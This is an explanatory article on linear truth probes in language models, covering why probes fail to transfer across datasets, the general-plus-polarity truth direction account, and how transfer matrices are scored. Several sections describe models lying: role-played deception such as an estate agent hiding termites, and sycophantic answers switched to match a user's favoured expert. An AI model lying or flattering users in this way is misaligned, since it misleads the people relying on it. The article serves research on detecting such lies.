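# Measuring whether truth directions learned on different datasets agree

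## Truth probes and two explanations of failed transfer

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train these probes to learn whether language models represent truth and falsehood internally, often because such a probe could help detect lies by flagging false outputs that the model internally represents as false. Training a linear probe produces a direction in the space of those numbers. Different datasets of statements often produce different directions, and a probe that classifies one dataset almost perfectly may do no better than chance on another, or even worse. This failure could mean that the model has no general representation of truth, or that it has one and the probe missed it.

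### From a statement to a probe vector

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers that each update them. An *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

These models pass information forward only. In "The city of Paris is in France", the activation at "Paris" cannot depend on "France", which comes later, so a representation of the whole statement's truth cannot appear before its last token. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether one does appear there in LLaMA-2-13B. The model was given a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and a cue to label it TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark then swapped in activations, one token and one layer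 at a time, from a copy of the prompt that had Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far each swap pushed the output toward TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered: those at the city's name, those at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark took the second group to hold the statement's truth value.

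Most later studies follow them and take the activation at the final token. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, however, the pattern appeared for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations. Researchers also have to choose a layer. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used layer 12 of Llama 3 8B because true and false statements differed most there, relative to the spread within each group.

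To train a probe, one runs "The city of Paris is in France" through the model, stores the activation *h* at the final token of the chosen layer, and attaches the label 1. "The city of Paris is in Australia" goes through in the same way and gets the label 0. A few hundred or a few thousand statements later there is a cloud of labelled points, and fitting a linear probe means finding a vector *w* such that the score *w*·*h* comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers usually subtract the average activation first, so that a score of zero is the natural dividing line. The vector *w* is the probe vector, and it points along the candidate truth direction. Two recipes for finding it dominate the literature:

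- The *difference-of-means* probe (also "mass-mean") sets *w* = μ₁ − μ₀, the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones.
- The *logistic-regression* probe picks the *w* for which the predicted probabilities σ(*w*·*h*), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), fit the labels best.

The two recipes need not give the same vector, even on the same data.

### The datasets that keep coming back

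Much of the work on transfer uses the datasets that Marks and Tegmark built from fixed templates. Their statements are simple enough that the models have very probably learned the relevant facts.

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of Paris is in France. | 1,496 |
| neg_cities | The city of Paris is not in France. | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'. | 354 |
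| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'. | 354 |
| larger_than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | 1,980 |

The opposed datasets help separate truth from features that depend only on a statement's wording. Inserting "not" into a statement about a city flips its label and changes almost nothing else. The two number datasets use every ordered pair of the same 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so each pair that makes a true statement in larger_than makes a false one in smaller_than. A feature that follows wording and ignores truth will therefore tend to correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in its opposite. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 in cities and at −0.63 in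 neg_cities, since after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

### Scoring a probe

*Transfer* is a probe's performance on a dataset it was not trained on. Many papers report it as accuracy, which depends on where the line between true and false is set. A probe may rank every true statement in a new dataset above every false one but get only half of them right, because all the scores are on the same side of zero.

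AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. It is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0 is also perfect separation, but in reverse, with every false statement scoring above every true one. This is very different from 0.5, because the probe has clearly picked up something systematic.

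A second measure, the separation d′ ("d-prime"), expresses the gap between the two groups in units of their spread. Project all activations onto the probe vector, take the mean score of the true statements minus the mean score of the false ones, and divide by the standard deviation within a class. If both sets of scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation *s*, the two measures are interchangeable. The difference between one random true score and one random false score is then itself Gaussian, with mean d′·*s* and standard deviation √2·*s*, and the chance that it exceeds zero is

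AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. With the sign kept, a d′ of −2 corresponds to 0.08. For scores that fall into several clumps the formula is only a rough guide.

### How the dispute began

The argument about transfer dates from 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a classifier on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so it gave no single truth direction, but the test has the same logic as a transfer test for a linear probe. At the best layer, average accuracy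 on the held-out topic was 71% for OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Azaria and Mitchell also checked for overfitting by retraining on the OPT data with the true and false labels randomly shuffled. The network could not simply memorise its training data, since its accuracy on that data reached only 62.5% with shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% with the real ones.

Few of those sentences contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30B and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Classifiers trained on the other topics got 81–83% of the plain scientific statements right, depending on the layer, and 37–41% of the negated ones. They got 43–56% of the negated statements about companies right. About half of the statements were true, so an uninformative classifier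 would have scored about 50%, and a score of 37% means that whatever the classifier had learned was partly reversed for negated statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann then made the task easier by adding the plain versions of all the facts under test to the training data, along with 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training sentences. Their candidates included "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". A classifier that had learned any of these would have scored well on the original test.

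The failure still occurs, though its extent depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, these probes separated held-out plain statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, their AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, but they transferred well in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues trace the failure to a second direction whose sign flips under negation.

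### What failed transfer might mean

Levinstein and Herrmann drew a conclusion about the classifier. It is tempting to go further and draw one about the model, and the two are easy to run together. Let a *shared feature* be one direction, present at a given layer, that separates true from false with the same sign on both datasets and on further datasets of the kind. The requirement of the same sign rules out a direction that reverses on negated statements. The requirement about further datasets rules out a direction that happens to fit two particular collections and nothing else. When a probe trained on one dataset fails on the other, there are then two explanations:

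- *Missing shared feature*: transfer fails because the model has no such direction at that layer.
- *Overfit probe*: such a direction exists, but the probe relied on sampling noise or on dataset-specific correlates instead.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on the question-answering benchmark TruthfulQA. It reached 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA items but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. They treated the two explanations as separate questions, asking whether such probes merely overfit spurious patterns and whether any hyperplane separates correct from incorrect answers across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) takes widespread transfer failure, together with low similarity between probe vectors, as evidence that each task has its own truth direction rather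 than a shared one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) call that inference flawed, because transfer can also fail when a general direction exists but nobody has found it.

Both explanations are plausible. A model trained only to predict text could develop a general truth feature because it would help with prediction. People who have just said something false are more likely to say something false next, so a model that infers early whether a passage is reliable will predict the rest of it better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) builds a toy world with this property and finds that true and false statements become linearly separable in the activations. The paper also warns that truth correlates with style, topic and word frequency in ordinary text. A model will represent those as well, and a probe can pick them up.

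The overfit-probe explanation covers two different faults. The first is sampling noise. The sp_en_trans dataset has 354 statements, far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3.1 8B activation. With more weights than examples, a logistic regression can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Part of the resulting vector then reflects accidents of the sample. This lowers accuracy on held-out statements from the training dataset, so testing on them will expose the fault, and training on more statements will reduce it. Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels to check for this kind of overfitting.

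The second fault is that a probe can learn dataset-specific correlates of truth, which held-out statements from the same dataset do not expose. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the wording of larger_than alone, using counts of words and letter sequences and no language model. Its accuracy was 0.99 on held-out larger_than statements and 0.00 on smaller_than. The classifier had learned about word order and number words, not truth. A statement that opens with "ninety-eight" is true for 43 of the 44 possible partners in larger_than but for only one in smaller_than. The difference-of-means probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.07 on the same transfer, close to what the wording cue would produce, while the one for the 70B model scored 0.55.

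Wording will not explain every failure. Garg's wording classifier was at chance (0.46) on the cities dataset, so a probe that succeeds there must be using information that the model adds to the wording. That information could still be a correlate of truth, such as how closely the model associates a city with a country.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the general point, which is older than truth probes, with a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. The network could use shape, but it could also use the number of white pixels, or the object's position if stars and moons tend to appear in different places. All three rules score equally well as long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, makes the point in terms of labels. If two properties agree on every training example,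 training a probe for one is the same calculation as training it for the other, and it returns the same vector. Nothing in the training data determines which of the two the probe measures, and held-out examples on which the properties also agree don't help.

This is why correlates are the hard case. Put beside a missing shared feature, they produce the same observations:

| Cause of failed transfer | Shared feature at this layer? | Held-out accuracy, training dataset | Accuracy on the other dataset |
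|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | yes | lowered | lowered |
| Dataset-specific correlates | yes | high | near chance, or below it |
| Missing shared feature | no | high | near chance, or below it |

The probe vector may be identical in the last two rows. In both, it points along something that correlates with truth in the training dataset but not in the other. The rows differ in whether the layer also contains a better direction, and the failed probe's scores give no information about directions it did not use.

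The answer may also lie between the two explanations. Ying and colleagues argue that a single model contains directions of every degree of generality, including some that are shared by certain kinds of statement but absent from others. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the other four. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A direction could therefore be shared by cities and Spanish translations but not by cities and sycophantic answers, so anyone claiming that a shared feature is missing has to name the datasets as well as the layer.

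## Why two datasets alone cannot decide

If a probe trained on plain city statements fails on negated ones, those two datasets alone can't show whether the language model lacks a common truth direction or has one that the probe missed. The reason is geometric and is easiest to see in an equation that Bürger and colleagues proposed to explain why probes fail under negation. The same equation shows what kind of further evidence would help.

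### Two directions

Bürger and colleagues used plain statements on six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, the home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. With a negated version of each, that makes twelve datasets. They approximated the activation of every statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for all twelve datasets. Because neg_cities has its own mean, μ includes any effect that the word "not" has equally on all its statements, and the other two terms describe only how true and false statements differ from that mean.

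| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Displacement from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The τ·p column shows that t_P tracks whether the city and the country match, regardless of whether the statement contains "not".

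To estimate t_G and t_P, Bürger and colleagues minimised the summed squared distance between the real activations and the approximations, using equally many statements from each dataset. This is ordinary least squares, and with balanced data it reduces to averaging. Write Δ_A for the mean of the true affirmative statements minus the mean of the false ones, and Δ_N for the same difference among negated statements, both taken after subtracting each dataset's mean. Then

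t_G = (Δ_A + Δ_N)/4 and t_P = (Δ_A − Δ_N)/4.

A difference-of-means probe trained on a balanced mixture of the two polarities has the vector 2t_G, so it finds the general direction without any special method.

### What a probe trained on one polarity finds

Bürger and colleagues point out that a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a combination of t_G and t_P. The calculation that follows is not in their paper, but it needs little beyond their equation. Reading the displacements off the table gives

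Δ_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and Δ_N = 2(t_G − t_P).

These are the vectors that two difference-of-means probes would learn, one from each polarity. Let t_G and t_P be orthogonal, with lengths g and h (from here on h is a length, not an activation). The dot product of the two probe vectors is 4(g² − h²) and each has length 2√(g² + h²), so

cosine = (g² − h²)/(g² + h²).

If t_G and t_P are not quite orthogonal, the denominator of the cosine changes but the dot product does not. The sign of the cosine therefore depends only on whether t_G or t_P is longer.

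We can calculate transfer if we also assume that activations within a class scatter equally in all directions, with standard deviation *s*. The affirmative probe then separates its own data with d′ = 2√(g² + h²)/*s*. Its d′ on negated statements is this value times the cosine. The direction t_G has a d′ of 2g/*s* on both datasets. The table is for a probe with a d′ of 4 on its own dataset, or an AUROC of 0.998.

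| h/g | Cosine of the two probe vectors | AUROC, affirmative probe on negated statements | AUROC, t_G on either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.955 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.977 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.045 | 0.897 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.012 | 0.814 |

In the row where g = h, t_G separates true from false statements in both datasets, with the same sign, at an AUROC of 0.977. Yet the two probe vectors are orthogonal and each probe is at chance on the other's data, as one would expect if affirmative and negated statements had nothing in common. Further down the table, the cosine is clearly negative and transfer is almost fully reversed, but a single direction still works on both datasets.

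A forum post by Marks, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, describes the g = h case more generally. If some property never varies in the training data (no statement contains "not", say), then truth and the XOR of truth with that property give identical labels, and the probe learns the sum of the two directions. If those directions are orthogonal and equally strong, accuracy falls to 50% when the property flips. To test a property other than negation, Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of city statements. LLaMA-2-13B linearly encoded even the XOR of the name with the presence of "not", which has no obvious use. Truth probes trained on the "Alice:" statements still transferred well to the "Bob:" ones, so h must have been small compared with g for that property.

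Real language models fall in several rows of the table. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation between average true and average false activations lies along each direction in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 12, t_G and t_P each account for about a third, which is close to g = h. The balance differs at other layers.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a case with h > g. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, that cosine makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G. The equal-noise formula would then predict AUROCs on negated statements of 0.19 for the affirmative direction and 0.87 for t_G. Both predictions are on the correct side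 of 0.5, but the measured values are further from it, most likely because real activations do not scatter equally in all directions.

The formula also bears on whether transfer fails because of the language model or the probing technique. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded, against Levinstein and Herrmann, that the language model causes the inconsistency. This is right in one sense, since the balance between g and h is a property of the language model. But an AUROC below 0.5 implies only that h exceeds g, not that g is zero, so the result gives no reason to think that Llama-2-7B lacks a shared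 direction.

There is some evidence that the model has such a direction, at least for cities. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) took four sentences about each city, as in the table of displacements, and searched layer 16 of Llama-2-7B for the directions along which the four contrast most. The first direction separated true from false held-out sentences of both polarities. The second separated sentences by whether the city and country match, which is what τ·p encodes, and the third by the presence of "not". They used only one topic, so the direction may be specific to cities, and they used a somewhat deeper layer than Bao and colleagues did.

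### The same picture without a shared feature

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that a shared feature is usually there. The algebra also runs backwards. Imagine a language model with no general truth feature, which represents the truth of city statements along a vector u and the truth of Spanish translations along an unrelated vector v. Let u and v be orthogonal and equally long. True city statements sit at +u from their mean and false ones at −u, and translations do the same along v. Now define

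t_G = (u + v)/2 and t_P = (u − v)/2,

and let p be +1 for cities and −1 for translations. Since t_G + t_P = u and t_G − t_P = v, the equation reproduces all four class means exactly. The new vectors are orthogonal, because their dot product is (|u|² − |v|²)/4 = 0, and they have equal length. This is the g = h row again. (This rewriting is not from Bürger and colleagues either, but a reader can check it by adding and subtracting.)

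In a two-dimensional example, true city statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while true translations lie at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives every true statement a score of 0.71 and every false one −0.71. So one direction classifies both datasets, even though the example was constructed with no connection between them.

"One shared feature plus a polarity feature" and "two separate features" are therefore two descriptions of the same four points, so no cosine or accuracy computed from those points can distinguish between them. Any two vectors can be rewritten this way, even if their lengths differ, although t_G and t_P are then no longer orthogonal. The one exception is v = −u, where t_G vanishes. The equation has two free vectors, so it can always fit the two mean differences from two datasets perfectly, but it can fail to fit the twelve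 differences from twelve datasets.

A third dataset can distinguish between the descriptions. If each dataset has its own unrelated feature, the true and false statements in the third dataset separate along some vector orthogonal to both u and v, and t_G classifies them no better than chance. If t_G is a shared feature, it separates the true statements from the false ones in the third dataset too. The definition of a shared feature therefore requires a direction to work on further datasets of the same kind.

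The third dataset must also stay out of training, because a joint probe could do well on every training dataset without any shared feature. If each of *n* datasets has its own feature, and these features are orthogonal and equally strong, the sum of the *n* feature vectors still separates every dataset, with d′ reduced only by a factor of √n. For twelve datasets that each have a d′ of 10 along their own feature, the sum has a d′ of 2.9 on every one, or an AUROC of about 0.98.

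Intervening on the language model's activations could also help, because it provides evidence other than class means. If pushing activations along u changed only the model's answers about cities, and pushing along v changed only its answers about translations, two separate features would be the better description. Bürger and colleagues did not test their two directions this way, but they list such interventions as future work.

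### What further datasets showed

"Truth is Universal" used more than two datasets. It estimated t_G and t_P from affirmative and negated statements on five topics, tested them on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. If each topic had its own unrelated truth feature, both directions would have scored about 0.5 on the topic left out.

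This settles the question for topics but not for polarity, where two explanations still fit the data equally well. The language model might have one truth feature for affirmative statements and another for negated statements, each common to all topics. These features would be Δ_A and Δ_N, and t_G would again be half the sum of two features. Leaving out a topic cannot test this, because the training data always contain both polarities.

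Statements that belong to neither polarity, such as number comparisons, can help decide which pair of directions better describes the plane. Bürger and colleagues projected the comparisons in larger_than and smaller_than onto t_G and t_P, and true and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P. They give this as their reason for describing the plane by t_G and t_P instead of by an affirmative and a negated direction. The other description is still possible, but it requires the extra assumption that comparisons draw equally on the affirmative and negated features. The comparisons also rule out the wording cue that Garg found, since any such cue would reverse between the two datasets.

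Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on these findings, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It scores a statement along t_G and along a third direction that points from negated to affirmative statements, then fits a logistic regression to the two scores. It uses the third direction because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds, and it does not use t_P. The table compares its accuracy with that of three other methods, all trained on simple affirmative and negated statements. Contrast-consistent search uses no truth labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores.

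| Classifier | Topics left out of training | Role-played lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Difference of means | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

Many of the remaining errors on new topics come from the threshold rather than the direction. TTPD misclassified about 200 statements in cities, all of them false, even though t_G ranks every true statement in that dataset above every false one. For inventors, the direction itself separated true from false statements poorly, and the same is probably true for scientific facts.

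The lies came from 26 role-playing scenarios, each in one version with an incentive to lie and one without. In one of them, LLaMA 3 8B plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Bürger and colleagues generated 208 replies, and the first author sorted them by hand into 49 clear lies, 55 clearly truthful replies and 104 that were ambiguous or unusable. The accuracies in the table are for the clear cases, which t_G ranked almost perfectly. On the 18 ambiguous lies, TTPD got 59% right.

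A classifier could also have learned to detect the incentive to lie rather than the lie itself. Such a classifier would misclassify honest replies given despite that incentive. TTPD classified 82% of these replies correctly on average, but there were only six of them. The role-play result is therefore suggestive, but much less solid than the one for topics.

Logistic regression matched TTPD on new topics but scored 15 points lower on the lies. Its vector separated the clear lies from the truthful replies with an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with roughly 1.00 for t_G, although both vectors came from the same kind of training data at the same layer. Someone who tried only logistic regression would have found weaker transfer and might have blamed the language model, even though a better direction was available.

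New sentence forms fall between new topics and role-play in how far they depart from the training data. Bürger and colleagues tested conjunctions ("It is the case both that … and that …"), disjunctions, and German translations of the original statements. Their method, TTPD, beat logistic regression and contrast-consistent search on the conjunctions and disjunctions, and its accuracy was only a few points lower on German than on English. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions to the training data barely improved the separation, and a principal-component analysis also suggested two main truth dimensions.

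Others have obtained similar results. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes trained on affirmative and negated statements generalise to conjunctions, disjunctions and open-domain facts in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, although plain logistic regression was erratic from layer to layer in Gemma. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) followed Bürger and colleagues in fitting a truth direction, this time in the larger Qwen3-32B. They used statements and their negations from just two topics, cities and Spanish translations. They then applied the direction unchanged to copies of the model they had fine-tuned on differing accounts of why people use AI chatbots. In each copy, claims from its own training documents scored as more true than the competing claims, and the effect was robust to negation.

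These results don't prove that t_G is a single feature in the language model's computation. In a comment on a summary of the paper, Kretschmar asked whether t_G might be a sum of other features, such as one that tracks truth in English but reverses in French. A probe built on such a sum would fail when the language changed. Bürger replied that he could not rule this out, since nobody can test every change of distribution, and that confidence would require many more tests. The results on German statements are evidence against this particular example, but the general problem is the same one that arises with two datasets. Different explanations can fit all the data tested so far, and each new kind of data may rule out only some of them.

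### What remains in cities

Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the activations contain truth directions beyond t_G and t_P. They removed the plane spanned by the two directions from the training activations and looked for a new truth direction in what was left. For cities, they found one that separated held-out city statements well. A direction trained this way on cities and neg_cities together failed on the other topics. They infer that individual topics have their own features that correlate with truth, so they drew the same number of statements from each topic when estimating t_G.

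The same layer therefore contains both a direction the topics share and a dataset-specific correlate, and a probe trained on cities alone mixes them. Its vector is proportional to t_G + t_P + f, where f is the part specific to cities. Suppose a second affirmative topic has its own f, and the two f vectors each have length *k* and are orthogonal to each other and to the shared plane. Then, as before, the cosine between the two probe vectors is (g² + h²)/(g² + h² + k²). If the topic-specific part is as long as the shared part, the cosine is 0.5 and each probe loses half its d′ on the other topic, even though the topics share both t_G and t_P.

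## Cross-dataset accuracy matrices

Most studies of transfer train one probe on each of several datasets, test every probe on every dataset, and arrange the scores in a grid. With *n* datasets, the *n* diagonal cells show each probe's score on its own dataset, and the other *n*(*n* − 1) cells show transfer between datasets. Papers differ on whether rows or columns represent the training datasets, so here *i* → *j* means a probe trained on dataset *i* and tested on dataset *j*.

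### Building the matrix

Researchers score a probe by picking a layer and a token, training on dataset *i*, and applying the resulting vector to every dataset. The diagonal cell, where the probe is tested on dataset *i* itself, requires statements that were not used to train the probe. Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of its dataset and kept the other 20% for the diagonal. For *i* → *j*, they could test on all of dataset *j* because they hadn't trained the probe on any of it.

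A random split can distort held-out accuracy when a dataset contains pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes such a dataset, in which a random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Held-out accuracy at one layer was 24%, because each such test example closely resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 56%. The cities dataset also comes in pairs, with one true and one false statement about each city. Transfer between cities and neg_cities has a related problem. Because the two datasets contain the same facts, transfer between them tests whether a probe copes with new wording but not with new facts.

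A transfer score means little without the score of a probe trained on the target dataset itself. An AUROC of 0.75 is a clear failure if the target's own probe reaches 0.99, but close to a complete success if that probe reaches 0.77. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* therefore includes a second grid showing how far each transfer score falls below the score of the target's own probe. A transferred probe can also score higher than the target's own. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU.

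*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 forum study, turns the comparison into a ratio called recovered accuracy. It divides the accuracy of *i* → *j* by that of the best probe trained on *j*, and caps the result at 100%. A random probe would score well above zero, but not the 100% that one commenter worried about, because the divisor is the best probe's accuracy. On a two-way choice, guessing recovers 51% if the best probe is 99% accurate, and 81% if it is 62% accurate.

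Garg avoids this by measuring from a floor, which is the score of a classifier that sees only the wording:

share recovered = (probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

For probes trained on the two number datasets and tested on Spanish translations, the floor was 0.49 and the best published accuracy was 0.97. With the ceiling set to 1, the probe recovered 94% of the range between the floor and the ceiling. This measure does not work when the floor is far below chance, as it is for larger_than → smaller_than, so Garg reports the raw score in such cases.

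### Thresholds, centring and averages

Accuracy can make transfer look worse than it is, because a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. Bao and colleagues used a probe trained on simple statements to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, about 55% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones, so the threshold was far too lenient for the new data. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, probes trained on six tasks and tested on a seventh accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases.

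Results on even a single dataset can vary widely with the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the threshold for a published deception probe. The probe originally appeared to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. With the error corrected, it caught 73.2%, although its AUROC would not have changed.

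Centring is a partial remedy. Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's mean activation before applying a probe, which shifts all the scores on that dataset by the same amount. This leaves AUROC within the dataset unchanged and, if half the statements are true, puts zero midway between the two class means. If 80% are true, the overall mean lies much nearer the true class. With Gaussian scores and a d′ of 3, the centred probe would classify 99% of the false statements correctly but only 73% of the true ones. Its overall accuracy would be 78%, slightly below the 80% achieved by calling every statement true, although its AUROC would be 0.98. Centring also requires a batch of target statements, which someone checking a single answer does not have.

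Average accuracy can hide how much a probe's results vary between datasets. A probe that scores 0.99 on three datasets and 0.03 on a fourth has the same average as one that scores 0.75 on all four. Scores of 1 and 0 average to 0.5, the same as guessing. Marks and Tegmark report averages in their main text and full matrices in an appendix. Their averages rise when neg_cities is added to cities in the training data, but most of that gain comes from one test set, neg_sp_en_trans. In a comment on the forum study, one of the two researchers added that in LLaMA-2-13B such pairing usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse.

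### High transfer in both directions

Ying and colleagues provide the broadest example, with datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The ethical dataset has 4,000 examples and the others have about 1,200 each. They also include two datasets of lies.

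The sycophantic lies come from asking Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions twice, the second time with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. An answer counts as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, which happened 8.5% of the time. Each lie has a matching control in which the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

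The "expectation-inverted" dataset puts the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because they go against what the user asked for.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | Held-out part of the same dataset | above 0.95 |
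| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Transfer among the five kinds is good in both directions. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer, the type of probe and the regularisation to maximise average transfer among the same five datasets. They did not tune these settings for the two datasets of lies.

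When accuracy is high for both *i* → *j* and *j* → *i*, some linear feature separates both datasets with the same sign, but that feature need not be truth. In four of the five datasets, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made each one false, sometimes by inserting "not". So "not" is probably more common among the false claims in all four, and a probe could be detecting that word. This would not easily explain transfer to the ethical dataset, where every answer is "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." and whether the answer is true depends on the action described.

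*Rift* (2026) reports a matrix in which every transfer cell is exactly 1.000. It covers honest and lying answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. The paper warns that the probe may have learned a surface structure that the lies in all three subjects share. With so few facts and perfect scores, this seems at least as likely as the probe having learned a general representation of deception.

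Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset, called likely, to test whether probes detect how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. It consists of 10,000 passages that LLaMA-13B generated and that have no truth value. Each ends with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained to tell the two endings apart was accurate on sp_en_trans, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95. It did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where probability and truth are anti-correlated, such as neg_sp_en_trans, where the correlation is −0.89. Probes trained on true and false statements often work on both plain and negated datasets, so they cannot be relying on probability alone.

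Transfer is better evidence for truth when the two datasets have little else in common. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on larger_than and smaller_than together classified more than 95% of sp_en_trans statements correctly with every training method they used. Number comparisons and translations share almost no wording, and Garg's floor confirms that wording does not carry over. The results were weaker in the 7B model, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features. Their datasets cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", because nearly every statement would get the same label under both.

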